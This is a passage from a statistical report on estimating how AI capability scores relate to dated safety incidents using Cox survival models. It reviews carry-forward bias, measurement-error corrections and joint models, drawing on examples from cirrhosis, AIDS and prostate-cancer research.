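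Neither study can show what an old evaluation does to γ. Li and colleagues recalculated their changing measures at every turn, and Bogdanov and colleagues used conditions that stayed fixed during a run, so no value went out of date. An analyst could still use Li and colleagues' data to hide the measures at most turns, carry the last visible values forward and see how far the Cox coefficients moved. That would test the method on language models, although the gaps would last a few messages instead of several months.

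### Scores and incidents in the same file

Estimating γ for deployed AI systems requires a dataset that links repeated scores to dated incidents. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) partly meets this requirement. Liu tracked six agent configurations in real use for 15 days, using a health score that combined 20 signals, such as response times and output consistency. The study collected 154,906 readings and found two episodes of degradation. Old readings are hardly a problem with data this frequent, but the score measures how reliably a system is working, which may have little to do with how much damage a skilled attacker could do with it.

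Two events are also far too few. The standard error of γ is roughly

1 / (s√d),

where s is the standard deviation of true capability among the systems at risk and d is the number of incidents. If s is 10 points, two incidents give a standard error of 0.07, as large as the value of γ in Heron's example. It takes about 25 incidents to bring the standard error down to 0.02, even if every score is accurate and up to date. Taking more readings of the same six systems would not make up for the missing incidents.

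Incident reports could eventually supply the numbers. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that incidents affected six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. This rate is per run and covers only tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Converting it into a hazard would require the length of each run, and estimating γ would require a breakdown by model, with each model's score at the time.

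The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. Those answers would help an analyst define the system at risk. If investigators also published the date, setup and result of that system's last evaluation before the incident, the analyst would know how old the carried-forward score was when the system failed.

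## A liver cirrhosis trial: the effect of out-of-date readings

Carrying a score forward would cause problems even if each evaluation gave a system's exact capability on the day of the test. Assuming such exact results separates the effect of a score's age from that of measurement error, because the only remaining fault is that the analyst keeps using the score after that day.

Andersen and Liestol (2003), in *Attenuation caused by infrequently updated covariates in survival analysis*, examined this fault using CSL1, a trial in patients with liver cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). They simulated data resembling the trial's, updating the patients' measurements only occasionally. This pulled the Cox coefficients towards zero, by an amount that depended on how the measurement changed over time. The attenuation could be substantial when patients' values kept drifting from an average and returning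 to it. It could also arise when values followed a trend and patients' updates came at different times.

### Values that return to their average

A patient with an unusually bad reading will probably be closer to average six months later. Old readings therefore exaggerate the current differences between patients. A gap of ten points in the old readings may correspond to a current gap of only six, so each point of an old reading appears to matter less than a point of a current reading does.

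The usual model for such a value is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Random shocks push the value around, and a pull proportional to its distance from the average brings it back. If a reading is a months old, the expected distance from the average today is the old distance multiplied by

exp(−θa),

where θ measures the strength of the pull. Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, show that the coefficient of a reading of age a is approximately γ multiplied by this same factor.

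With θ at 0.1 a month, the factor is 0.74 after three months and 0.55 after six. If tests come every six months and incidents are equally likely at any point between them, the average factor is

(1 − exp(−0.6)) / 0.6 ≈ 0.75.

A true γ of 0.07 would then come out at about 0.053, although every test was exact.

The average approximates the attenuation well when incidents are rare and capability is normally distributed. It is less accurate when incidents are frequent, because systems that have an incident leave the comparison. Among systems with the same old score, those whose capability has since risen most are the most likely to leave, so those that remain are less capable than the formula predicts. This happens more among high scorers, which flattens the relationship a little further. Putter and van Houwelingen found that the formula became less accurate when they raised the baseline death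 rate. Using the average also assumes that incidents don't cluster soon after tests, when readings are fresh, or just before the next ones, when readings are stale.

Most systems also differ in ways that last. If a share ρ of the variation in capability is permanent, the factor becomes

ρ + (1 − ρ) exp(−θa).

The factor never falls below ρ, however old the reading is. When half of the variation is permanent, the average factor for six-monthly tests rises from 0.75 to 0.88.

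Clarke, Shipley and Lewington found that medical studies relying on a single early reading underestimated associations with disease by about one-third in the first decade, one-half in the second and two-thirds in the third. Those figures reflect measurement error as well as the reading's age. But if measurement error reduces the association by the same proportion in each decade, the reading's increasing age alone must have halved the apparent association with disease from the first decade to the third.

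### Values that move in other ways

Out-of-date readings don't always attenuate γ. For normally distributed values, the general attenuation factor is the covariance between the old and current values divided by the variance of the old values. In a random walk, where values don't tend to return to a mean, this factor is exactly 1. The old reading is still the best guess of the current value, so if all systems are tested at the same time and incidents are rare, the estimate of γ is approximately correct.

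The factor can exceed 1. Suppose two systems start at zero, and one gains four points a month while the other gains five. At month 6 they score 24 and 30. By month 9 their true capabilities are 36 and 45, a gap of nine points, but the analyst is still using the six-point gap from month 6. Each point of the old score then appears to have 1.5 times its true effect, so a true γ of 0.07 looks like 0.105. Cao and Fine (2019) warn in *On the proportional hazards model with last observation carried forward covariates* that even the direction of the bias from carry-forward is extremely difficult to know in advance.

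Sudden jumps behave differently again. Putter and van Houwelingen also consider a covariate that switches once from 0 to 1 and stays there, as it might when somebody publishes a better harness for a system. If the switch multiplies the hazard by R, and a share π of the systems recorded as 0 have since switched, the apparent hazard ratio is

R / (1 + (R − 1)π).

So if a better harness quadruples the hazard, but 30% of the systems recorded as lacking one have since acquired one, the harness will appear only to double the hazard.

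AI systems could plausibly follow any of these patterns. A lead that comes from a clever harness may fade as people adapt the harness to rival models, which would resemble a return to the average. Differences that come from the weights should last longer. But a stronger model may also gain more from each new tool, which would widen the gap between systems. The medical results can't show which pattern dominates. To find out, evaluators would need to test the same released models repeatedly, with gaps of different lengths, and see how well early scores predict later ones. Clarke and colleagues similarly recommend that medical studies repeat measurements at varying intervals for at least a sample of participants.

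### Drift that all systems share

Harnesses and other tools might also improve every system by the same amount. If all the systems take their tests at the same time, old readings then do no harm to γ, because they act like an equal shortfall in every score. Let c be the number of points that each system has gained since its last test. In the Cox lottery, the chance that system i has the incident becomes

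exp(γ(Xᵢ − c)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(Xⱼ − c)).

The factor exp(−γc) appears in every term and cancels. For example, three systems with true capabilities of 60, 50 and 40 might have scores of 54, 44 and 34 on file, each 6 points too low. Their chances of being the one with the incident are still about 57%, 28% and 14%.

The crossing date is still wrong. If the limit is 50, the middle system has just reached it, but the record will show 44 until the next test.

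The missing six points inflate the estimated baseline hazard to exp(0.07 × 6), or about 1.5, times its true value. The estimate drops back after the next test, then climbs again as the new readings age. Multiplying this inflated baseline by the hazard multiplier from the outdated score gives the correct total, so in principle the analyst could still date the crossing of a hazard limit. But detecting this repeated rise and fall requires many incidents. An analyst who assumes a constant baseline loses the correction, as does one who applies the estimate to a system with a different test schedule.

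"At the same time" means at the same point on the Cox model's clock, which for Heron counts days since release. Even if every company tested all its models each January and July, a model released in December and one released in March would have readings of different ages 200 days after release.

Staggered tests bring the attenuation back. When all systems gain g points a month and the ages of their readings are spread evenly between zero and d months, the old scores differ partly because of when the tests happened. The estimated γ shrinks by a factor of about

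s² / (s² + g²d²/12),

where s is the standard deviation of true capability among the systems. With six-monthly tests, a spread of 10 points and growth of one point a month, the factor is 0.97, which is hardly worth worrying about. Growth of three points a month reduces it to 0.79. If the systems are also more alike, with a spread of only 5 points, it falls to 0.48.

The analyst can easily correct this fault by adding the age of each reading to the Cox model as a second covariate, whose coefficient then accounts for the shared growth. The correction fails if some systems grow faster than others, because two readings of the same age may then be out of date by different amounts.

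### Giving old readings less weight

Andersen and Liestol proposed several simple adjustments and compared them with more complicated methods in simulations and on the CSL1 data. The complicated methods could work well when updates were frequent, while the simple ones could have advantages in larger datasets with infrequent updates. AI developers have infrequent updates but small datasets, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either kind of method for them.

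Cao and colleagues built on the idea, which they credit to Andersen and Liestol, of using earlier readings as well as the latest one. At each incident, their method weights every past reading according to its age. Cao and Fine's later version keeps only the latest reading, as ordinary carry-forward does, but still reduces its weight as it gets older. In their simulations the weight is proportional to

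1 − (a/b)²

for readings younger than b, and zero for the rest. The cut-off b is called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of four months, a one-month-old reading gets 94% of the full weight and a three-month-old reading gets 44%.

Heron's incident came on day 310, when its last score was 70 days old. With a bandwidth of 60 days, that incident would drop out of the calculation. Heron could still count among the systems at risk when a rival had an incident, provided Heron's score was recent on that day.

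A narrow bandwidth reduces the bias but throws away more data. Cao and Fine therefore narrow it gradually as the number of subjects grows, and the estimate then converges on the true value without any model of how the covariate moves. They tested the method on simulated subjects with a true coefficient of 1.5 and an average of eight scheduled readings each. When 15% of the subjects were censored and the bandwidth was chosen automatically, the results over 1,000 simulated datasets were:

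| Subjects | Average bias | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The bias almost vanishes, but precision improves slowly. Nine times as many subjects cut the standard deviation only to about half, whereas in an ordinary Cox analysis with complete data it would fall to a third. Nobody has records of 900 deployed AI systems, most with an incident, so an unbiased estimate from this method could easily be too imprecise to use.

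Cao and colleagues also assume that the timing of tests is unrelated to the covariate and to the events, which fails if staff order tests because a model seems dangerous. Cao and Fine partly relax this assumption by letting the timing depend on the measured value. Both papers treat each reading as exact, so neither version of the method removes the attenuation caused by noisy scores.

The theory in the 2015 paper also requires that, at every point in time, some subjects are likely to have a recent reading. If every AI system is tested at exactly six and twelve months after release, no system has a recent score when an incident occurs in month 11. Staggered tests therefore help meet this requirement, although they worsen the estimate of γ under ordinary carry-forward.

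When measurement continues after an event, Cao and colleagues' method can use readings from before and after it, which makes the estimate converge faster. This approach would suit a deployed model that stays on the market unchanged after an incident, but not one that the company restricts.

### Modelling the time between tests

Weighting old readings avoids any assumption about what happened after the test, while a joint model estimates how the value tends to change between readings.

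Jiang, Cook and Zeng (2020) do this in *Mitigating bias from intermittent measurement of time-dependent covariates in failure time analysis* with a multistate model, in which a patient moves between a few distinct states. They first worked out how the bias from carry-forward depends on how the medical marker changes, how often patients visit the clinic and how common the event is. In simulations, the bias agreed with these calculations and the joint model's estimates performed well. They also applied both carry-forward and the joint model to data on bone markers and skeletal complications in patients whose cancer had spread.

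*Cost-Effective Biomarker Studies for Cox Regression with Serial Biospecimens* (Chen and Cook, 2026) describes a model of this kind with three states, which are a normal marker, an elevated marker and failure. For AI, these could be capability below a limit, capability above it and the first incident. The model estimates the rate of each move between states from all the subjects' records. For a subject whose last reading is some months old, it then calculates the probability of each state today and uses those probabilities as weights to average the hazards.

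Suppose a system was below the limit four months ago and has had no incident since. Its hazard is 1% a month if it is still below the limit and 4% if it is above. Carry-forward uses 1%. If the model puts the chance of an unobserved crossing at 25%, the hazard is

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% = 1.75%.

Unlike the weighting methods, the multistate model also gives a probability that the crossing has already happened, so it is more useful for dating a crossing if its assumptions hold.

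Chen and Cook's joint analysis assumes that the chance of moving between states depends only on the present state, not on how the patient got there, and that the timing of visits carries no extra information about the patient's condition. Neither assumption fits AI well. A system that has been just below a limit for months may be more likely to cross it than one that was far below until yesterday, but a model with two broad states treats them alike. Companies also test early when something looks wrong, so the timing of tests can carry information about the system. Xie (2021), in *Failure Time Analysis with Discrete Marker Processes under Intermittent Observation*, found that the bias from carry-forward also depends on how strongly visits are related to the marker, and extended the joint model to include the visits themselves. The extended model requires further assumptions about moves that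 nobody observes directly, which Xie says must be modelled sparingly.

Chen and Cook also examined using just one reading per patient. Carrying forward the value from either the first or the last stored sample severely underestimated the marker's effect, even when visits happened at unrelated times. Using an AI model's release-day score for its whole deployment would be similar.

Their alternative is to analyse every stored sample for a few randomly chosen patients and only the first sample for each patient in another group. Across the conditions they tried, the most efficient design used between 5% and 25% of its tests on the complete series. The repeated readings show how the marker changes over time, and the model uses that pattern to interpret the single readings.

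An AI company could imitate this by keeping Heron's weights and dated copies of public harnesses. It could later measure what Heron can do with the harnesses that were available on day 200. This measurement would miss private methods that attackers had at the time. The company would also have to randomly select which systems to test, rather than testing only those with incidents.

### Predicting from the last reading

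Carry-forward has a good defence that needs none of these corrections. A company deciding what to do today knows the last score but not today's capability, so it needs to estimate the risk of a system with that score. The coefficient of an old reading is lower than γ because old readings are less informative about current risk, so the lower coefficient may be the right one for prediction.

Landmark analysis does this deliberately. The analyst picks a date, takes all the subjects who have had no event by then, and relates their readings on that date to what happens afterwards. For AI, the analyst could take every system that had no incident in its first six months after release and relate its month-6 score to whether it has one in the next six months. The analyst treats the score as a fixed starting point, so doesn't claim that capability stayed the same.

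The standard Cox model with a changing covariate is poorly suited to this task because it usually can't predict survival over time, as Fisher and Lin (1999) point out in *Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Proportional-Hazards Regression Model*. A forecast for next month would need next month's capability, which the model does not predict.

Evidence from heart disease supports the defence. Sweeting, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction*, followed 13,153 people who had up to four blood pressure readings, about three years apart. Of these people, 2,340 had a cardiovascular event. Using the average of all readings so far predicted events modestly better than using only the first. Complex methods, including a joint model, added little more. So a method can be better at estimating a coefficient without predicting much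 better who will fall ill. The result might not carry over to AI systems whose capability rises quickly, since an average of past scores would lag further and further behind.

A predictive coefficient is also correct only for the follow-up used to estimate it. Putter and van Houwelingen simulated a covariate that switched from 0 to 1, with a true coefficient of 1. The landmark estimate from year 10 averaged 0.48 when they followed everyone until death. When follow-up instead ended between years 7.5 and 12.5, with the same covariate and hazard, the estimate averaged 0.81 because the analysis gave more weight to deaths soon after the reading.

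A change in the testing interval has a similar effect. Anthropic went from three months to six, and a company that did the same might keep using its old risk model. Take systems whose capability returns to a shared average with θ at 0.1, a true γ of 0.07, and one system that scored 20 points above average at its last test:

| Reading | Coefficient per point | Hazard compared with an average system |
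|---|---|---|
| From today | 0.070 | 4.1 times |
| Three months old | 0.052 | 2.8 times |
| Six months old | 0.038 | 2.2 times |
| Any age, with tests every three months | 0.060 | 3.4 times |
| Any age, with tests every six months | 0.053 | 2.9 times |

After the change, the old model overstates this system's hazard, putting it at 3.4 times the average when the correct figure is 2.9. For a system 20 points below average, it understates the hazard at 30% of the average instead of 35%, so low-scoring systems look safer than they are.

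The baseline is also wrong under six-monthly tests. If the shared average rises by a point a month, the three-monthly baseline includes 1.5 months of growth since the last test, the average age of a reading on that schedule. With six-monthly tests, the average age is three months, so the old model leaves out 1.5 points of growth on average and 4.5 points just before a test. At that point, the omitted growth alone makes the hazard of an average system about 37% higher than the model predicts, so the company will tend to date the crossing of a hazard limit too late.

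The defence can still hold after the change if the model accounts for the age of the reading. Zheng and Heagerty (2005), in *Partly Conditional Survival Models for Longitudinal Data*, measure time from each reading and let the reading's coefficient vary with that time. Follow-up from one reading continues after the next arrives, so a company that tests every three months already has data on what happens six months after a score. It could use these data to estimate the new coefficients and baseline before lengthening the interval.

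Those estimates assume that the intermediate test changed nothing. But under the old schedule, a company might have restricted a model after a high score at month 3, lowering the hazard until month 6. Under the new schedule, nobody sees a score at month 3, so the model stays unrestricted for another three months.

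## CD4 counts in AIDS trials: correcting for measurement error

So far this report has treated each reading as exact on the day of the test, with its age as the only source of error. AIDS researchers could not assume this. HIV destroys CD4 lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and doctors follow the infection by counting these cells in blood samples. A patient's count varies within a day and over longer periods, and the laboratory adds measurement error. Doctors took counts only at clinic visits, and the counts ended if the patient died. CD4 counts therefore had all three weaknesses of a carried-forward series, and statisticians developed several of the standard corrections while working on them.

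### A stand-in for survival

In the 1990s, researchers hoped that CD4 counts could shorten AIDS trials. Waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die took a long time, whereas a drug could change the count within weeks. Tsiatis and Davidian (2004), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, recall a heated debate over whether the count could replace survival as the measure of a drug's success. Tsiatis and two colleagues proposed a test in 1995, using a Cox model with an extra term:

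h(t) = h₀(t) exp(γX(t) + ηZ).

Here X(t) is the patient's true CD4 level, and Z is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest. More CD4 cells mean a lower risk, so γ should be negative. η measures any effect of the drug on risk that does not come through the CD4 count. If the drug works and η is zero, its whole benefit comes from raising the count.

Noise in the counts can distort this test. Suppose a drug raises the true level by one unit, γ is −0.5 and the whole benefit comes from that rise. If noise shrinks the estimate of γ to −0.3, the missing −0.2 is added to the estimate of η. The drug then appears to cut the death rate by 18% through some other route, so a perfect stand-in looks imperfect. An analyst who compares open-weight AI models with closed ones "at the same score" faces the same problem, because part of any difference in true capability will look like an effect of openness.

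In *Modeling the relationship between survival and CD4 lymphocytes in patients with AIDS*, De Gruttola, Wulfsohn and colleagues examined two trials of the drug zidovudine, one against a placebo and one comparing two doses. They smoothed the CD4 counts before fitting Cox models. Average counts rose by 71 cells per cubic millimetre in the first trial and 46 in the second, then declined. The latest count predicted death best, and the risk rose sharply below 50 cells. But patients on the placebo had a higher death rate than treated patients at every CD4 level, and the rise in counts explained only a small part of the drug's benefit. Smoothing removes only some of the noise, so the remaining noise could account for part of the benefit that the counts didn't explain, though probably not most of it.

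### The hazard among systems with the same record

In 1982 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what happens to a Cox model when the analyst has noisy scores instead of true values. Take all the systems that have the same scores on file and have had no incident by time t. Their true capabilities differ, so their hazards do too. The share of the group that has an incident in the next instant is the average of the members' individual chances, which gives

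h(t | scores) = h₀(t) × E[exp(γX(t)) | scores so far, no incident before t].

E[ ] is the average over the group. The step assumes that, once X is known, the scores give no further information about the hazard. This assumption fails if a company restricts a system because of a high score, since the restriction lowers the hazard.

The condition "no incident before t" lowers the average hazard, because systems whose risk rises faster are less likely to meet it. Suppose 1,000 systems all score exactly 41 on release day, when their hazard is 1% a month, and nobody tests them again for a year. Half gain three points a month and half gain one. With γ at 0.07, the hazards at month 12 are 12.4% and 2.3% a month. If all the systems were still running without an incident, the average would be 7.4%. But only about 290 of the fast group have reached month 12 without one, compared with 414 of the slow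 group, so the average among the remaining systems is 6.5%.

Simple regression calibration leaves this condition out. It predicts each system's capability from its scores without accounting for the fastest systems leaving, so in this example it would treat the remaining systems as an even mix.

It also averages capability before applying the exponential that converts it into a hazard, although the formula requires averaging the hazards themselves. Among the systems without an incident at month 12, average capability is 62.9, which converts to a hazard of 4.6% a month instead of 6.5%. This shortcut fails here because the group contains two kinds of systems 24 points apart. Ye, Lin and Taylor (2008) note in *Semiparametric Modeling of Longitudinal Measurements and Time-to-Event Data* that it works well when the possible true values lie close together.

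If the possible values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the average has an exact form:

E[exp(γX)] = exp(γm + γ²v/2).

The shortcut keeps γm and drops γ²v/2. If v is the same for every system, dropping the term doesn't distort the estimate of γ, because the baseline absorbs it. It distorts the estimate somewhat when one system has ten scores on file and another has one, because v is much larger for the second. With γ at 0.07, a variance of 25 raises the hazard by 6%, while a variance of 140, roughly that of the mixed group above, raises it by 41%.

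### How far noise shrinks the coefficient

The simplest case has one current score per system, W = X + error. Let true capability be normal with mean μ and variance s² across systems, and let the error be classical and normal with variance σ². If incidents are rare, so few systems have left that the condition "no incident before t" hardly matters. The best prediction of a system's true capability is then

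E[X | W] = μ + λ(W − μ), where λ = s² / (s² + σ²).

The variance around this prediction is λσ² for every system. Putting both into Prentice's formula gives

h(t | W) = h₀(t) exp((1 − λ)γμ + λγ²σ²/2) × exp(λγW).

Only the last factor depends on the score, and its coefficient is λγ. So the noise shrinks γ by a factor of λ, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between systems. The other factors go into the baseline.

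With the 7-point standard error of a 50-task test and a standard deviation of 10 in true capability, λ is 100/149, or 0.67, and a γ of 0.07 is estimated as 0.047. If the systems under study are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, the same test error lowers λ to 0.34 and the estimated coefficient to 0.024. A study of only the leading companies' newest models could therefore find almost no link between scores and incidents even if true capability and incidents are strongly linked.

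Using old scores shrinks the estimate of γ further. When capability keeps returning to its average, testing every six months multiplied the estimate by about 0.75. Measurement error multiplies it again by λ, so with λ at 0.67, the estimate is about half the true value.

An analyst who knows λ can divide by it. *Variational biomarker pooling with calibration for time-to-event outcomes across multiple clinical studies* does this with a slope from a separate calibration study, and gives the variance of the corrected coefficient as

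Var(g)/λ² + g² Var(λ)/λ⁴,

where g is the uncorrected one. If g is 0.035 with a standard error of 0.010, and λ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the corrected γ is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.024. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. Correcting the bias has made the estimate much less precise, partly because λ is itself uncertain.

### Predicting each trajectory

Dividing by λ works when every system has one score of the same quality. Real records contain different numbers of scores from different dates, so the analyst needs a model of how the true value moves. The usual choice for CD4 counts was a straight line for each patient:

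X(t) = A + Bt.

The starting level A and slope B follow a normal distribution across patients. Each reading equals the value on the patient's line plus an independent normal error with constant variance. This is a linear mixed model.

Regression calibration fits the mixed model to all the readings to estimate the average line, the spread of lines around it and σ². It then predicts each patient's line as a compromise between that patient's readings and the average line, and enters the predicted values into the Cox model as if they were true.

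The more data supports a prediction, the less it moves towards the average. Suppose capability stays constant, with the 10-point spread and 7-point error from before and an average of 40. A system with a single score of 60 has a predicted capability of 53. With four independent scores that average 60, the prediction is 58.

Fitting the mixed model once, to everybody's data, skews the estimated average line towards patients who survived, because those who get worse quickly die early and contribute few readings. Predictions for these fast-declining patients also depend most on that average, because they have so little data. Philipps and colleagues attribute the bias they found in this method to these shortened records.

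The single fit also uses future readings. A patient's predicted level in March depends partly on their reading in June, which exists only because they were still alive then. The Cox model does not allow this, for the same reason that it does not allow drawing a line between two of Heron's scores.

Ordinary Cox software also tends to report standard errors that are too small, because it treats the predictions as known values. Philipps and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the second step 500 times, each time using different plausible results from the first step.

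### Refitting the model at every death

Tsiatis, DeGruttola and Wulfsohn had already avoided both drawbacks in their 1995 analysis of CD4 counts and survival. At each death, they fitted a new mixed model using only patients still at risk and only readings taken up to that day. They used it to predict those patients' current CD4 levels, then compared the prediction for the patient who died with the predictions for the others at risk. Statisticians now call this method risk-set regression calibration.

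Refitting accounts for a condition that simple calibration leaves out, which is that the system has had no incident so far. In the example with two kinds of systems, average growth is two points a month at release. Among systems without an incident at month 12, it is 1.8, because the fast-growing systems are more likely to have had one. If the remaining systems had regular test scores, a model fitted to them at month 12 would tend to give 1.8.

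But Tsiatis and Davidian explain why some bias remains. The prediction formula assumes that levels and slopes follow a normal distribution. Even if they do at the start, deaths remove patients mostly from one end of the distribution, so the survivors' distribution becomes lopsided and the formula fits them less well with each death. The method also still uses the shortcut of averaging before taking the exponential.

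The refitted predictions are also noisier. Few patients may be left to fit by the last few deaths, and each prediction extends a line beyond the patient's last reading, while a single fit to the whole record mostly fills in between readings. Ye and colleagues expect the single fit to do as well or better when events are rare, because the group at risk then hardly changes. They cite earlier work on constant exposures, in which refitting helped mainly when the exposure had an extreme effect on failure or censoring, and the two methods otherwise performed similarly.

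AI incidents may be rare enough for the single fit, but AI records are also short. With 25 incidents among 40 systems, the last refit would use at most 16 systems, many of them with two or three scores. Those remaining systems would also be very different from the original group, so neither the single fit nor refitting would be safe in that case.

Both versions depend on the shape of the line. Ye and colleagues studied PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to track prostate cancer. After radiotherapy it falls, stays low for a while and then rises exponentially before the cancer returns. A straight line can't fit that pattern, so they used a flexible curve for the average patient and let each patient's level deviate smoothly from it. Their Cox model included the current PSA level and its rate of change. A version for AI might show that a system improving quickly is riskier than a stable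 one with the same capability, perhaps because its safeguards are out of date. But even a flexible smooth curve handles sudden jumps badly, including the overnight jump in capability that a new harness can produce.

### One likelihood for readings and deaths

In 1997 Wulfsohn and Tsiatis stopped treating prediction and survival as separate steps. Wang and Zhong (2024), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Survival Data*, call their paper a landmark. It writes down the probability of everything in a patient's record, both the readings and the time of death, for a given line, and then averages over all the lines the patient might have. Without the treatment term, the contribution of patient i is

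Lᵢ = ∫∫ [h₀(Tᵢ) exp(γXᵢ(Tᵢ))]^δᵢ × exp(−∫₀^Tᵢ h₀(u) exp(γXᵢ(u)) du) × Πⱼ f(Wᵢⱼ | Xᵢ(tᵢⱼ), σ²) × p(A, B) dA dB.

Tᵢ is the time of death or the end of follow-up, and δᵢ is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. The parts of the formula are:

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [h₀(Tᵢ) exp(γXᵢ(Tᵢ))]^δᵢ | The hazard at the moment of death, if the patient died |
| exp(−∫₀^Tᵢ h₀(u) exp(γXᵢ(u)) du) | The chance of surviving until then on this line |
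| Πⱼ f(Wᵢⱼ given Xᵢ(tᵢⱼ), σ²) | The normal probability density of the readings, if this line is the true one |
| p(A, B) | How common such a line is among patients |

The joint likelihood is the product of all the patients' contributions. The analyst looks for the γ, baseline, error variance and distribution of lines that together maximize it.

The survival factors make an incident evidence about the trajectory that led to it. Each system that scored 41 at release is equally likely to be gaining one point a month or three. If a system has an incident at month 5, the joint likelihood gives the steeper line about twice the weight of the shallower one, so the chance that it was gaining three points a month rises to 66%. If it reaches month 5 without an incident, that chance falls only to 49%. In both cases, carry-forward would still use the score of 41, and simple calibration would predict 51.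 The joint likelihood instead weights both lines by how well they explain the whole record.

This is how the method handles measurements that stop at the event. It treats the event that ends a short record as evidence, along with the measurements in the record. Multiple imputation uses the event similarly when it fills in missing values.

The double integral can't be solved exactly in the usual Cox setting, so Wulfsohn and Tsiatis used the expectation–maximization algorithm. It starts with a guess at the parameters and calculates how plausible each line is for each patient. It then updates the parameters, weighting each line by its plausibility, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Wang and Zhong describe the algorithm as stable but slow, and it does not directly produce standard errors. They also report that later work proved that no other regular method gives more precise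 estimates asymptotically, provided the model is correct.

The same fit also gives the analyst the baseline, which dating a hazard crossing requires.

The assumption that the model is right is a strong one. Tsiatis and Davidian call a line that stays fixed throughout a patient's life "admittedly a gross simplification". Some researchers add a random process that lets each patient's CD4 level run above or below the line for a time, which makes the computation harder. Adding the process also changes what γ means. With the line alone, γ is the effect on risk of the patient's general CD4 level, whereas the added process lets short-term ups and downs affect the risk too.

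Cao and Fine object that such models depend heavily on assumptions that can't be tested because they concern unobserved values. Tsiatis and Davidian are more optimistic about one assumption, that patients' levels and slopes are normally distributed. When they drew the levels and slopes from a distribution with two peaks, a joint model that assumed normality still estimated γ well. But every simulated patient still followed a straight line. Their result is therefore reassuring if AI systems fall into a strong group and a weak group, but not if their capability stays flat for months and then jumps.

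### The conditional score

In 2001, Tsiatis and Davidian proposed a method that still assumes a straight line for each patient and normally distributed measurement error, but assumes nothing about how levels and slopes vary across patients. It treats each patient's A and B as unknown numbers and arranges the calculation so that both terms drop out of it.

At each incident, the analyst fits an ordinary least-squares line to each system's own earlier scores and extends it to that day. There is no pull towards the average. Call the result X̂. Its error is normal with variance v = qσ², where q depends only on the test dates:

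q = 1/m + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)².

Here m is the number of tests so far and t̄ is their average date. The best-fitting line through Heron's scores from days 0, 120 and 240 reaches 60.7 on day 310, the day of the break-in, while carry-forward uses 57. With a test error of 3 points, q is 1.59 and X̂ has a standard error of 3.8 points. This is larger than the error of a single test because the line extends 70 days past the last score.

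The chance that a system has true capability X, gives the estimate X̂ and has an incident in the next instant is proportional to

exp(γX) × exp(−(X̂ − X)²/2v).

Multiplying this out shows that X̂ and X appear together only in the term X(X̂ + γv)/v. If there is no incident, the same term is XX̂/v. So everything the data reveal about X at that moment is in one number,

S = X̂ + γv for the system with the incident, and S = X̂ for the others.

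Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic. Once S is fixed, the chance of an incident no longer depends on the unknown X:

h(t | S) = h₀(t) exp(γS − γ²v/2).

The lottery works much as before, with each system holding tickets in proportion to exp(γS − γ²v/2). The last term corrects for noise, which on average inflates exp(γX̂) by a factor of exp(γ²v/2). For Heron, γv is 1.0 when γ is 0.07, so S is 61.7. S depends on γ, so the analyst has to search for the value of γ that solves the equation. Without noise, v is zero and the procedure becomes the ordinary Cox calculation.

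This freedom makes the estimates less precise. In simulations modelled on an HIV trial, they varied at least one and a half times as much as those from the joint likelihood, so matching its precision would take more than twice as many patients. The method also excludes any system with fewer than two scores. The internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would probably have had one at most, so its incident would be left out. If the most dangerous systems tend to fail before their second test, the method will miss the incidents that matter most.

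### Why somebody ordered the test

The joint likelihood and the conditional score differ in another way that matters for AI. Both allow irregular test dates, but for different reasons. Under the joint likelihood, the decision to test or withdraw a system may depend on its past scores, but not on anything else about its true trajectory. Under the conditional score, the decision may depend on the true trajectory, but not on the errors in past scores, which in practice means not on the scores themselves. Tsiatis and Davidian set out these conditions, which for an AI company would work out as follows:

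| Reason for an extra test | Joint likelihood | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| The date was in the schedule from the start | Allowed | Allowed |
| The last score was close to the limit | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Engineers know from daily use that the system is improving fast | Not allowed | Allowed |
| An attack is already under way | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating one does not guarantee a biased result. But a company that tests early both after high scores and after warnings from its staff satisfies neither set. It should at least record why it ordered each test. An analyst could then include the staff's warnings in the model, so that some of the previously hidden reasons for testing would be accounted for.

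All of these methods also need the error to average zero and be independent across tests. They estimate σ² from the scatter of scores around each system's line, so they miss any error that recurs at every test, such as error from reused tasks or weak elicitation.

### From a smaller coefficient to a later date

The CD4 researchers wanted γ, but an AI developer would use it to find a date. Suppose the highest acceptable hazard is 20 times the hazard at X = 0. A system starts at zero and gains one point a month on a coarse scale where γ is 0.4, and the baseline is constant. It reaches the limit when exp(0.4t) = 20, so the crossing comes at

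t = ln(20)/0.4 = 7.5 months.

If noise has halved the estimate to 0.2, the same calculation gives 15 months, so the company would believe it had twice as long as it does. More generally, multiplying γ by λ divides the calculated time to the crossing by λ. A λ of 0.9 moves the date to month 8.3, and a λ of 0.75 moves it to month 10.

This calculation holds the baseline at its true value, which no analyst knows. In practice, analysts estimate both γ and the baseline from the same noisy data, and the errors in the two partly offset each other. When attenuation shrinks the estimate of γ, the estimated baseline shifts to compensate, so the model still predicts about the right number of incidents for systems with average scores. It therefore overestimates the hazard for systems of below-average capability and underestimates it for those well above average.

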